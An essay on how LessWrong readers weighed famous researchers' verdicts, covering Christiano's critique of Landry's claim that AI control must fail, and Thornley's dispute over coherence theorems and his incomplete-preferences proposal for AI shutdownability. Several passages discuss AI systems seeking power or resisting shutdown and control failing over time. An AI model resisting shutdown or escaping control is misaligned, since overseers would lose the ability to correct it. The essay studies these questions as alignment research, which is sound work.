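Readers can give a lot of weight to a few words from Yudkowsky even when he says how little he has checked. *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies* includes his verdict on self-other overlap, a proposal to make an AI model represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that it will be less likely to deceive them. Yudkowsky called the proposal "Not obviously stupid on a very quick skim". He added that he would have to read it properly to find out where it was stupid, but that he rarely gave such a positive review on a first skim.

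One reader later remarked that if Yudkowsky needed eight months to find the flaw, there might not be one. That reader treated his silence as a second, stronger endorsement, though Yudkowsky may never have gone back to the post. Another reader objected that the proposal included no way to measure when a model is thinking about itself. It could only compare the model's internal activity on texts that seem to refer to it with its activity on texts about others. Later readers can examine that objection regardless of who wrote it.

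Praise from Yudkowsky doesn't automatically bring funding. He called a plan for enhancing human intelligence one of the most important projects in the world and wrote, "Somebody should fund it." A user called niplav replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had about $19.8 million at the end of 2023 and could probably pay for the proposed primate experiments itself. Another reader wanted more people to look for dangers in the plan before anyone funded it.

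Yudkowsky's response to Wei Dai in August 2009 gave readers much more to work with. LessWrong was only months old, and Dai began *Towards a New Decision Theory* by explaining that he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing his own theory soon, so he had assembled an alternative, partly from ideas already under discussion on the site. Dai asked what an AI should do, given its own source code and everything it remembers and perceives. His "updateless" answer was, roughly, that it should follow the policy that looks best in advance, even after learning which situation it is in. Yudkowsky replied that there might be an argument that forces people to accept this, based on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In the puzzle, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you far more, but only if it expected you to pay on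 tails. An agent that expects such offers would want to be the kind that pays. Yudkowsky also called the theory "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards" and spelled out what accepting it would mean for reasoning about one's own existence. When Dai asked why he hadn't explained his own theory earlier, Yudkowsky answered with a post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which listed the ideas readers would need to reconstruct it. Dai's post has a modest 84 points but drew 148 comments, and readers criticised both theories. One of them declined to become the kind of agent that Yudkowsky's theory describes, and thought that Dai's idea was close to vacuous too.

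## A damning verdict: Paul Christiano on Forrest Landry's impossibility argument

Forrest Landry's argument that nobody can keep general AI safe in the long run is much harder to check than the SolidGoldMagikarp finding, which readers could check in a minute. The man who brought the argument to LessWrong needed months to follow it. Paul Christiano read a little of Landry's writing, explained in a comment why he would not read more, and predicted that scientists would regard it as crankery. In January 2024, a researcher who had decided not to read Landry's work quoted that prediction in a discussion about whether a training programme deserved funding.

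### An outsider and his interpreter

Landry is a philosopher from outside the alignment field. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, the host introduces him as the author of a "fairly voluminous amount of writing" on the risks of advanced AI, which includes the dialogue *No People as Pets*. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary for lay readers, reports the dialogue's conclusion that aligning a general AI from outside is strictly impossible in the long term, and that any attempt to use one will end in the death of all carbon-based life.

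Remmelt Ellen, who posts under his first name, took on explaining Landry's argument to LessWrong. He helps to run AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which newcomers to the field join small research teams. At first he disliked Landry's ambiguous prose and confidence, and some of Landry's answers during a three-hour call struck him as "word salad". After months of asking questions, he decided that Landry's definitions were sensible and had seemed strange only because they were unfamiliar.

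Ellen told this story in a post about "presumptive listening", his name for the habit of judging an unfamiliar argument before hearing it out. He warned readers not to expect a short, precise and intuitive summary. He had written seven summaries, and each needed long one-on-one explanations before even patient readers could follow it. He also reported that most of the dozens of AI safety people he and Landry had spoken to were sceptical at once and soon found reasons to stop. Landry was therefore struggling to find readers before Christiano commented on his work.

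### Why control would eventually fail

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit, sets out the clearest version of the argument in nine steps. The argument concerns AI that can maintain itself, make its own parts and keep learning without human help. Such a system would be a large population of components, such as chips, programs, factories and mines, and the argument treats the system as evolving.

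No system can sense or predict everything that its actions will cause. As the AI repairs itself, learns new code and builds new hardware, it will therefore change in ways it did not foresee. Some of those changes will make a component better at lasting or spreading, and natural selection will favour them whatever the AI's original goals were, much as it favours a cancer cell that escapes the immune system. To keep pursuing those goals, the AI would have to find and correct all such changes before they built up. According to the fifth step, no system can have that much control.

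The rest of the argument explains why the drift would kill us. Machines and living things need different physical conditions. Manufacturers melt silicon at more than 1,400°C to make chips, while humans need surroundings close to room temperature. Components that reshape their surroundings to suit themselves will outcompete those that don't, so the planet will gradually become more suitable for machines and eventually lethal to organic life. Neither the AI nor its designers need to intend this. Landry and Ellen call the process "substrate needs convergence", where "substrate" means the material something is made of.

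Most alignment research aims to give an AI the right goals. If Landry is right, good goals only delay the outcome. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from general AI is not to build it.

Ellen agrees that the fifth step is the crux. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues only that the step is plausible and leaves its proof aside. It compares two kinds of physical system. In a gas, the molecules' random movements average out, so we can predict the pressure without following each one. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't foresee what its actions will do. One reader objected that a superintelligence that let such errors build up would have to be oddly incompetent, and suspected that any proof assumed infinite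 time. Another pointed out that people, despite their limits, run some systems with very low failure rates.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the fifth step. Suppose each century carries a 1% chance that some change escapes correction and ends organic life. The chance of surviving 100 centuries is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. Any fixed risk, however small, eventually leads to extinction. But suppose the AI keeps getting better at catching errors, so that the risk halves every century. The risks then add up to at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%, and life has at least a 98% chance of lasting forever. Ellen believes that the risk must grow instead, because adding components increases the number of possible interactions faster than it increases the system's ability to track them. That could be true, but it needs a proof. General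 limits on prediction don't provide one, since a controller can correct an error without foreseeing it.

The most careful critic in the comments on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen's later explainer, valued its attention to what machines physically need, which may shape the future more than the goals they start with. But the critic thought Ellen had described a plausible scenario, not the logical necessity he had promised. The critic argued that machines might move elsewhere in the solar system, and that a more powerful species can restrain itself for a very long time, as India's Hindu majority has done by not eating cattle. Ellen replied that a population of components can't decide as one to leave, and that the ones that stayed would be enough to destroy us. He rejected the comparison with cattle because it left out what makes self-sufficient machinery different. His answers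 explain why restraint might break down, but they don't establish that it must do so.

### What Christiano objected to

Christiano commented on the post about presumptive listening before Ellen had written that explainer. He said that he had just tried to read some of Landry's work, lightly rather than with the deep engagement Ellen was asking for, and that he would briefly explain why he was stopping. He had followed the links behind the claim that AI safety is impossible and arrived at a short essay by Landry.

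In the essay, Landry writes that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning general AI is "100% impossible". Christiano thought this would be an exaggeration even about perpetual motion machines, which physicists have excellent reasons to rule out. Landry also likens his proof to Galois theory, which explains why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Christiano knew both and said he would very much like to see a similar argument about alignment. But he thought Landry probably didn't have one, because cranks often make such comparisons and a real proof of this kind would be among the most impressive feats of formalisation ever.

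He then looked for the steps of the proof and didn't find them. The essay repeatedly mentions "inherent limits" on engineering without stating them. It relies on an "IM triple", which it doesn't define and which Christiano could not find through Google. It doesn't link to a fuller version. Landry notes that a self-modifying AI could have unpredictable long-term effects. Christiano answered that the same is true of having a child, and that nothing in the essay distinguished the two.

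His most technical objection concerned two theorems from computer science. The halting problem shows that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, and Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do. Landry uses them to suggest that nobody can determine whether an AI still has the intentions its builders gave it. Christiano called the theorems "at best an allegory" for the argument. This seems right, because the theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they design it to make that easy. To apply the theorems to AI, Landry would have to show that no safe design belongs to the class of programs we can analyse.

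Near the top of his comment, Christiano wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He was predicting how other people would react, and in the next sentence he allowed that their reaction might reflect a blind spot. He mentioned it because he thought it suggested that the next step should be clearer explanations. But "crankery" is a harsh word, and readers were bound to remember it better than the caveat.

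### Replies that answered him and replies that did not

Ellen wrote a very long response, much of it quoted from Landry. Landry's best answer was that a child grows up to need the same air, water and temperatures as everyone else, whereas machinery that keeps expanding needs conditions that would kill us. Christiano had failed to find this distinction, and the essay would have been much better with it.

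Christiano also conceded a small point to Landry about perpetual motion, which the conservation of energy rules out. He said that claiming to be certain it is impossible would be "a forgivable exaggeration". This doesn't support Landry's claim about AI, because Landry had not identified a comparably well-established law that rules out alignment.

A commenter called Slider complained of an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a strict standard applied only to the side one dislikes, because people often say "proof" when they mean an argument they are ready to defend. Christiano agreed that the word covers a range from near-certainty to a hopeful sketch, but he thought Landry's essay fell outside that range altogether. He would have had more sympathy if the author had said he wasn't using the word as mathematicians do.

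Ellen made a similar complaint about Christiano's own research. Christiano had once written that it "feels" as if it should be possible to avoid the worst failures of alignment, and LessWrong readers had accepted this without a proof. Ellen was right that nobody had proved alignment possible either, and that a forum full of alignment researchers will welcome the claim that it is possible more than the claim that it isn't. But a claim presented as a hunch needs less support than one presented as completely certain.

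He also argued that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to build a technology that might kill everyone. That is a good reason for caution about building general AI, and one can accept it without believing Landry. But it is irrelevant to Christiano's complaint that an essay advertised as a proof didn't contain one.

Ellen and Landry relied heavily on a comparison with Gödel. They argued that if he had announced his theorem in a short outline, a famous mathematician could have dismissed him in the same way, since the method was new and the conclusion hard to believe. That may be true, but Gödel published his proof, so sceptics could check it line by line. Christiano asked Ellen for a link to the explicit proof if there was one. When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* later asked for a proof of the fifth step, Ellen replied that there was no point in discussing the formal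 reasoning until people understood the argument's overall shape. This made the argument almost impossible for a busy critic to test, because any objection might only mean that the critic had not yet spent enough time on it.

Landry's own contribution can't have won over many readers. He explained that he had deliberately used the "100%" wording as a kind of spice, expecting it to provoke people who cared more about social signals than about rigour. He then accused Christiano of crankery for rejecting the laws of physics, which Christiano had not done. Landry had little reason to complain about losing an impatient reader, since he had worded the claim to drive such readers off.

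Ellen's response fell to −20 before one reader gave it a strong upvote, saying it contained more work and reasoning than most comments on the site. Some of the downvoters may have sided with the more famous man. Others had their own reasons to dislike the response, which was several times longer than the comment it answered and insulted that comment's author.

However, readers did not reject everything Ellen wrote on the subject. One of his other posts on Landry's ideas fell to −46, but the later explainer received 47 upvotes on LessWrong by his count. It made the same argument on the same site, also under Ellen's name. If Christiano's verdict had settled the matter for most readers, a clearer version should have failed too. Its reception suggests that he was right about what the argument needed next.

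### A quotation in an appeal for money

By January 2024 AI Safety Camp was running its ninth edition without funding. Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that there would be no tenth unless donors helped. One private donor had given €5,000, and five more had offered $7,000 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, but the camp would receive the Manifund money only if the total there reached $28,000.

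Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, replied that there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse, and suggested several. MATS, the programme that had trained Rumbelow and Watkins, had become more prestigious and probably took the best applicants. The camp's recent editions had produced few papers, and its organisers had commissioned the assessment of its impact themselves. Ellen also kept sharing Landry's writing, which Kwa was 90% sure was "obvious crankery". As evidence that others shared this opinion, Kwa quoted Christiano's sentence and cited the post with −46 points and the generally hostile response.

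Kwa linked to Christiano's comment but did not mention that Christiano had read only lightly before writing it, or that he had then asked for clearer explanations. Ellen asked Kwa to judge whether his reply to Christiano had been reasonable. Kwa answered, in the LessWrong copy of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, "I have no idea because I don't understand it." Kwa added that Landry's work was hard to read and more than 90% likely to be crankery, so Ellen must understand why Kwa didn't read it. Kwa did not want to rely on personal judgement, which might be biased, and saw no alternative except "some kind of social proof", which Kwa admitted had flaws.

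Christiano read an essay, quoted the passages he objected to and disclosed how little he had read, so anyone could compare his complaints with the text. He had no obligation to read hundreds of pages by a stranger, and by stopping he deprived Landry of only one reader. Kwa, however, used that verdict as evidence about Ellen's ability to recognise good research, and therefore about whether a programme with more than a hundred participants deserved support. As in the worked example of copied votes, the quotation made it look as if one more person had examined Landry's work when no additional person had. The −46 score may not have been independent evidence either, since some voters could have seen Christiano's comment.

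In Kwa's defence, donors have to decide quickly, and Kwa was unusually frank about deferring, so other readers could discount the opinion accordingly. Ellen answered with social proof of his own, which doesn't show that the argument is sound. He pointed out that Landry had received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, and had discussed the argument for six hours with the researcher Anders Sandberg.

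### How much the verdict weighed

Kwa's comment has 91 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, while the appeal itself has 87. The comment covers too many subjects for its score to show how many voters cared about Landry, so the replies are more informative. Lucius Bushnaq, who revealed that he was the private donor, agreed that Ellen had been posting "cranky technical stuff" when Bushnaq attended the camp in 2022. But he called the camp fantastic and doubted that he would have become an alignment researcher without it. His reply has 43 points. Marius Hobbhahn, another former participant, supported continuing the camp and estimated that it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as MATS. His comment has 39 points.

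Bushnaq had debated the argument with Ellen and Landry in a shared document and found it entirely unconvincing. He was one of the people best placed to confirm Christiano's low opinion, but he still gave the camp money because he thought Ellen's views on this question had little effect on what participants learned. Linda Linsefors, the other organiser, explained why that could be true. She and Ellen chose projects separately, most of the projects were hers, and she thought alignment was probably possible. One reader who had first found Kwa's criticism helpful changed sides after reading the responses, and considered the objection to Ellen less important because Linsefors was responsible for most of the projects.

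The funders had also made their decisions before Kwa quoted anyone. Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, explained that he judged it mainly by the project leads. He found almost all of them and their research directions unexciting, and much worse than in earlier years. He had considered funding just the teams he liked, but there were too few. His explanation doesn't mention Landry or Christiano, but it leaves open whether Ellen's reputation had already affected who applied to lead projects.

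Peter Barnett, who had attended in 2021, worried about Ellen's part of the camp for a related reason. Most of its projects involved advocacy against AI development, and Barnett feared that careless advocacy would make people in AI safety look crazy or uninformed. Ellen's recent posts prompted this worry. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good overall.

*AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that by the end of April the appeal had raised just enough to pay the two organisers for one more edition. The ninth edition had by then finished with 159 participants, the most so far. Kwa's comment may have reduced the amount raised, but it may also have increased it, because the criticism led several former participants to defend the camp in public.

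Ellen's association with Landry's argument did more visible damage the following winter, when the camp was raising money for its eleventh edition. One critic, apparently Habryka, since a reply calls him Oliver, wrote that he wasn't supporting the camp mainly because Ellen seemed to have "gone off the deep end". Otherwise he would have considered filling the funding gap himself. He said he knew of three or four conversations in which people had hesitated to take part because of Ellen. When Ellen asked what this was based on, he complained that the arguments were incomprehensible and objected to how Ellen reacted whenever anyone tried to explain what was wrong with them. He added that people had already spent many hours trying. He did not appeal to Christiano, and by then he didn't need to, because Ellen had been defending the argument in public for years.

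Linsefors answered that Ellen had never accepted a project she would have rejected, and that without someone as committed as him the camp would have about an even chance of shutting down each year. The camp has survived, and Groundless Alignment, a group that runs projects within it, invited applications for an edition from January to April 2026.

### Ellen's second thoughts and the missing mathematics

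Commenting on the 2024 appeal, Ellen accepted some of the blame for how readers had treated Landry. He regretted sharing several of Landry's pieces that were too unpolished to guide anyone through the reasoning. He thought he should have waited until he had a single explainer that people in his circles did not find extremely unintuitive. He had become more selective about what he posted and preferred to talk to established researchers one at a time.

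He also theorized that a forum post can survive any two of three handicaps (an unknown author, counterintuitive reasoning and an unwelcome conclusion), and that Landry's work had all three. Readers do seem to be more patient with famous authors, but the theory leaves out how clearly a post is written. Christiano had asked Ellen to improve the clarity, and it was the most obvious difference between the explainer and the posts that failed.

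Two months later, in a comment under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, he sounded more bitter. He described a "famous research insider" who had done some light reading, found one claim that seemed obviously untrue and confidently dismissed the whole argument, while the outsiders' response got downvoted. This description was unfair to Christiano, who had listed many faults and never claimed to have refuted the argument.

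Ellen has not changed his mind about the conclusion. Writing as Remmelt on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, he still maintained that there are "actual limits to control" and that nobody knows how to constrain machinery that keeps learning by itself. He has also raised money to work on the part of the argument that Christiano could not find. AI Safety Camp reports that a project he leads with Sandberg to formalize the uncontrollability of general AI received $305,000 in grants. Sandberg and two mathematicians have been working on a simplified model of the fifth step, in which the possible interactions among an AI's components grow faster than the AI's capacity to control them. During the dispute over the eleventh edition, Ellen told his critic that he looked forward to people's responses once a core part of the argument was in mathematical form.

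## An objection the author answered: Elliott Thornley on coherence theorems

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued on LessWrong that some theorems its members had been citing for about fifteen years did not exist. Yudkowsky and Habryka replied that he was wrong. Thornley answered them, other readers joined in on both sides, and his post now has 126 points and more than 120 comments. Anyone who doubted Thornley could work through his main example in a few minutes, whereas Christiano had looked for the steps of Landry's proof and failed to find them.

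Thornley was an experienced academic researcher but new to alignment. On his LessWrong profile, where he writes as EJT, he describes himself as a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute who had mostly worked on the moral importance of future generations. He wrote the post during a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He thanks "Dan" for help posting it to the Alignment Forum, probably meaning Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. Hendrycks also commented on a draft. Thornley therefore had a way around the membership rules that had frustrated the doctoral student in interpretability.

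### What the theorems were supposed to prove

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 10, 4 and 0. It will give up a guaranteed 4 for an even chance of 10 or 0, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is more than 4.

Many writers on the forum have argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will choose in this way. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs their argument. They start from the claim that an agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They then claim that advanced AI systems won't follow such strategies, and conclude that these systems will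 be expected-utility maximisers. Writers often add that such systems will seek power and resist attempts to shut them down.

The claim about dominated strategies was common. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth summarised the theorems as showing that a system either maximises some utility function or throws away resources. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gave a more careful version, allowing that an agent may never face the situations where it would lose out. Yudkowsky defended the idea in a 2019 essay with the slogan that all roads lead to Rome. Thornley's appendix quotes fourteen papers, posts and other texts that he thought made the mistake, several of them by Yudkowsky.

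He then looked up what the theorems actually establish. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
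- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it can't be outweighed.

This doesn't establish what happens to an agent that breaks a condition. Two similar theorems, by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, have the same limitation. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities can be led into bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky's essay named as one of the real coherence theorems, concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

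### The egg and the album

Completeness looks trivial, because an agent offered two things has to take one of them or walk away. Thornley replied that there are two ways to have no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the album the same number as both the egg and the egg plus $1, even though the agent prefers the egg plus $1 to the egg alone.

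Such an agent seems open to a money pump, a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that is certain to leave it worse off. Thornley discusses an example that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. Suppose the agent holds the egg and $1. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent, having no preference, accepts. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent again has no reason to refuse. It now has the egg but not the dollar. If the gap is wide enough, the trader can repeat the trades and take another dollar.

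But the agent was free to refuse either trade. Thornley proposed that it never take an option worse than one it had already turned down. After giving up the egg and $1, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

Thornley proved that the rule is safe in general for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the rule forbade one option at the second step and the only option left was even worse. Then both options would be worse than the one the agent turned down at the first step. An agent that could foresee this would not have turned that option down.

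One reader found a flaw in the rule's wording. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a gamble it prefers and wins only $10. If someone then offers it $49 for the $10, the rule forbids the trade, because $49 is worse than the $50 it declined. Thornley agreed that this was silly and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since its earlier choice.

A more basic objection comes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments for all four conditions. Responding to a proposal of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson wrote that an agent holding the album has no reason to care that it once could have kept the egg and the dollar, because that option is gone and neither of the remaining options is better than the other. His account there had 9 karma and three comments, though probably few people have written as much about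 money pumps.

Thornley answered this in a footnote. Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the forum's claim was a prediction about what advanced AI will do. An AI could follow the rule even if a philosopher thought it irrational to consider options it no longer has. That seems right, and it is enough to block the prediction, but it doesn't settle whether training would produce such an AI.

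### Replies from Yudkowsky, Habryka and others

Habryka commented on *There are no coherence theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, then copied his comment to LessWrong. He wrote that the post "does actually seem wrong" but that he was too busy to give details. He considered completeness reasonable and the argument against it very weak. He mostly objected to the title, arguing that the theorems exist and concern coherence, and that nobody would call a post "There are no voting impossibility theorems" merely because their assumptions can fail. Ben Pace, who also works on LessWrong, objected to changing the language to deny that the theorems exist.

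Thornley replied that people could use the term "coherence theorems" however they liked, but that no theorem on the list supports the first step of the argument. This was a good answer, although he could have avoided much of the dispute by choosing a less provocative title.

Habryka also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem "very dumb". Thornley said he was working on it. Another user linked two old comments with such examples, and Habryka found that he had strong-upvoted both at the time. Habryka later called the case against completeness a decent contribution and said he only wished Thornley hadn't accused everyone else of an error.

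Yudkowsky was more dismissive, and signed off with "Have a nice day!" He wrote that Thornley didn't seem to realise that representation theorems and coherence theorems differ, and offered to complete the missing proof himself. He argued that if you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, he can charge you a penny for each trade around the circle, leaving you where you started but three pennies poorer. If you have no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle, and he didn't expect you to object. He claimed that this argument and the complete class theorem together amounted to a coherence theorem and refuted the post.

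EJT answered both parts, arguing first that the penny trades show only that an agent should avoid circular preferences, a weaker condition than transitivity. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C, which violates transitivity without creating a circle. Second, EJT argued that an agent that follows the rule would object to the harmful swap, so Yudkowsky had assumed what he needed to prove.

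Yudkowsky compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He then described an agent with a gap in its preferences, but he used only letters for its options and admitted that he didn't know what further detail Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky's request for concrete behaviour was reasonable, and Thornley never gave him a vivid example of a capable AI that acts this way.

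The most interesting criticism came from less famous users. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an agent that sticks to its past choices will look more and more like one with complete preferences, and that after enough trades an observer might be unable to tell the two apart. Thornley called these "great points" and said he still had to work out his view. Lucius Bushnaq, the donor who had found Landry's argument unconvincing, returned to the thread after seeing people cite the post elsewhere. He argued that decision theory deals only with behaviour, so Steiner's observation was enough to defeat Thornley's argument. Thornley replied that we can't predict what an agent will do next from its behaviour alone. An agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it enjoys trading.

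One participant in the discussion also conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it chose a utility function at random before a game and then followed it throughout. Thornley replied with a published theorem that roughly matched the conjecture. This may be a coherence theorem in a weaker sense, but it permits the incomplete preferences that Yudkowsky wanted to rule out.

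### Losing by passing up a gain

Yudkowsky's best objection was that agents are dominated "when they forego free money", and not only when someone pumps money out of them. Suppose the agent has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus $1. If it refuses the first trade because it doesn't prefer the album, it ends up with a dollar less than it could have had.

The comment has 5 points in the LessWrong copy of Thornley's post, where three of Yudkowsky's other follow-up comments have 1, 4 and 6. Few people read that far into a long thread, so the scores are weak evidence of what readers thought, but readers clearly didn't give him much support. Two of them asked how the agent in the post was dominated, and one noted that an agent with a preferential gap between an apple and a banana would still accept a banana and $10,000 for its apple. Yudkowsky did not reply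 there.

Thornley had already discussed missed gains in the footnote about Gustafsson. Wentworth had earlier suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Thornley noted that an agent following this rule avoids the loss but misses the gain.

Wentworth and David Lorell developed the objection in detail in June 2023. Thornley had entered an alignment contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to make an AI accept being shut down. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they call his entry "excellent" and then try to show why the idea fails. They drew on an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, given in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, that optimising systems have reason to avoid passing up certain gains as well as to avoid losses.

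Wentworth and Lorell picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, the two share a pizza. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about anchovy. If one of them vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, they may miss a later chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They would do better to agree in advance to let some of these trades through, perhaps by lottery. Such agreements fill in the missing preferences, so the committee becomes an expected-utility maximiser.

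In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley answered with what he called the Caprice Rule. The agent looks at where each available series of trades would lead, rejects any that ends in something worse than another would, and chooses freely among the rest. Applied to the egg and the album, the three ways of trading compare as follows:

| How the agent trades | Has the egg and $1; offered the album, then the egg alone | Has the egg alone; offered the album, then the egg and $1 |
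|---|---|---|
| Accepts any trade it has no preference against | Ends with the egg alone, having lost $1 | Ends with the egg and $1 |
| Trades only for something it prefers | Keeps the egg and $1 | Keeps the egg alone, missing $1 |
| Caprice Rule | Ends with the egg and $1, or with the album | Ends with the egg and $1, or with the album |

Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that small decision trees like these are a poor model of the world. Thornley extended the rule to cover uncertainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pepperoni trade will be available, and the agent would take it 80% of the time if it were. Trading mushroom for anchovy is then a lottery with a 40% chance of pepperoni and a 60% chance of anchovy. The agent can compare that lottery with mushroom, and whichever it picks, it has not knowingly chosen something worse. It may still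 miss out on pepperoni, but only in the way someone misses out by not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

He also showed that commitments don't always help. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, and there is a 50% chance that choosing A will miss a free gain and a 50% chance that choosing B will. If it picks A with probability p, its chance of missing the gain is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. Committing to one option reduces the risk only if the two chances differ. If they are 60% and 40%, committing to the option with the lower chance reduces the risk to 40%.

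Thornley's answers refute the claim that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid certain loss. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still applies to the design of agents, because completing an agent's preferences might be useful when a person or training process shapes it in advance. Thornley conceded that ordinary training might make this hard to avoid. In the original thread, he had also begun to doubt that one should assume an advanced AI knows its future trades.

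### From money pumps to the off switch

Sami Petersen then devised a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences. It guarantees that they could not have done better given their knowledge and values, even if their understanding of the world is wrong. His results hold for decision trees of any size or complexity, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint.

Thornley wanted AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they wouldn't resist being switched off. An AI that wants to achieve something usually has a reason to resist. He proposed training AI systems to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an AI would rather finish five tasks in an hour than four, but would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two. This lack of preference has to be a preferential gap rather than indifference, because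 if the AI were indifferent, any small benefit from the second hour would break the tie and give it a reason to resist. A preferential gap can remain despite such benefits, just as the extra dollar doesn't decide between the egg and the album.

Thornley set out the plan on LessWrong in February 2024. Later that year he and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, with a reward that shrank when an agent kept choosing the same run length. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while still collecting rewards efficiently within each. In a 2025 paper, he proved that under some further conditions an agent with these preferences maximises expected utility but ignores how likely it is to be shut down at any given time. It is unknown whether the method would work in a far more capable system.

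Thornley himself had written in his contest entry that an agent might let the gaps in its preferences that keep it safe disappear, which he called a serious limitation. Agents usually want to keep their preferences, because with different ones they would make choices that look worse from their present point of view. But an agent with a gap between two outcomes loses nothing by its own standards if it later comes to prefer one of them.

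### Why the post survived

Forum users had been upvoting posts that questioned coherence arguments for years. LessWrong's page on *Coherence Arguments* lists a 2018 critique by Rohin Shah with 129 points and a December 2022 question about the field's focus on expected-utility maximisers with 116. Thornley's post has a similar score of 126, and Yudkowsky's own essay has only 149. If the replies from Yudkowsky and Habryka lowered the post's score, they didn't lower it enough to set it apart from similar posts.

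Academic standing can't explain much of its success. On the same page, a link to *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, an academic paper by the philosopher Adam Bales on the same question, has 22 points and one comment. Thornley's own shutdown proposal got 50 points on LessWrong. Links to papers tend to attract fewer readers than essays do, and the proposal was long and technical. Still, LessWrong readers seem to have been more excited by the claim that their best-known writers had been wrong for over a decade than by the philosophy.

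The title probably drew many of the readers, but the argument was precise enough to be hard to dismiss. Readers could check whether Thornley had described each theorem on his list correctly, and his example of the egg and the album fit in a paragraph. Most of the prominent objections were about the meaning of "coherence theorem" or whether real AI systems would have gaps. He could answer these questions or leave them open without giving up his main claim. He also replied to almost everyone and admitted it when they had found a problem.

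Some readers took the post as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. One said that its appendix showed he could write with great confidence and disdain for others "and still be wrong (if this post is right)". Because that judgment depends on the post being right, a reader who cites Thornley as proof of Yudkowsky's unreliability without checking the example is also deferring.

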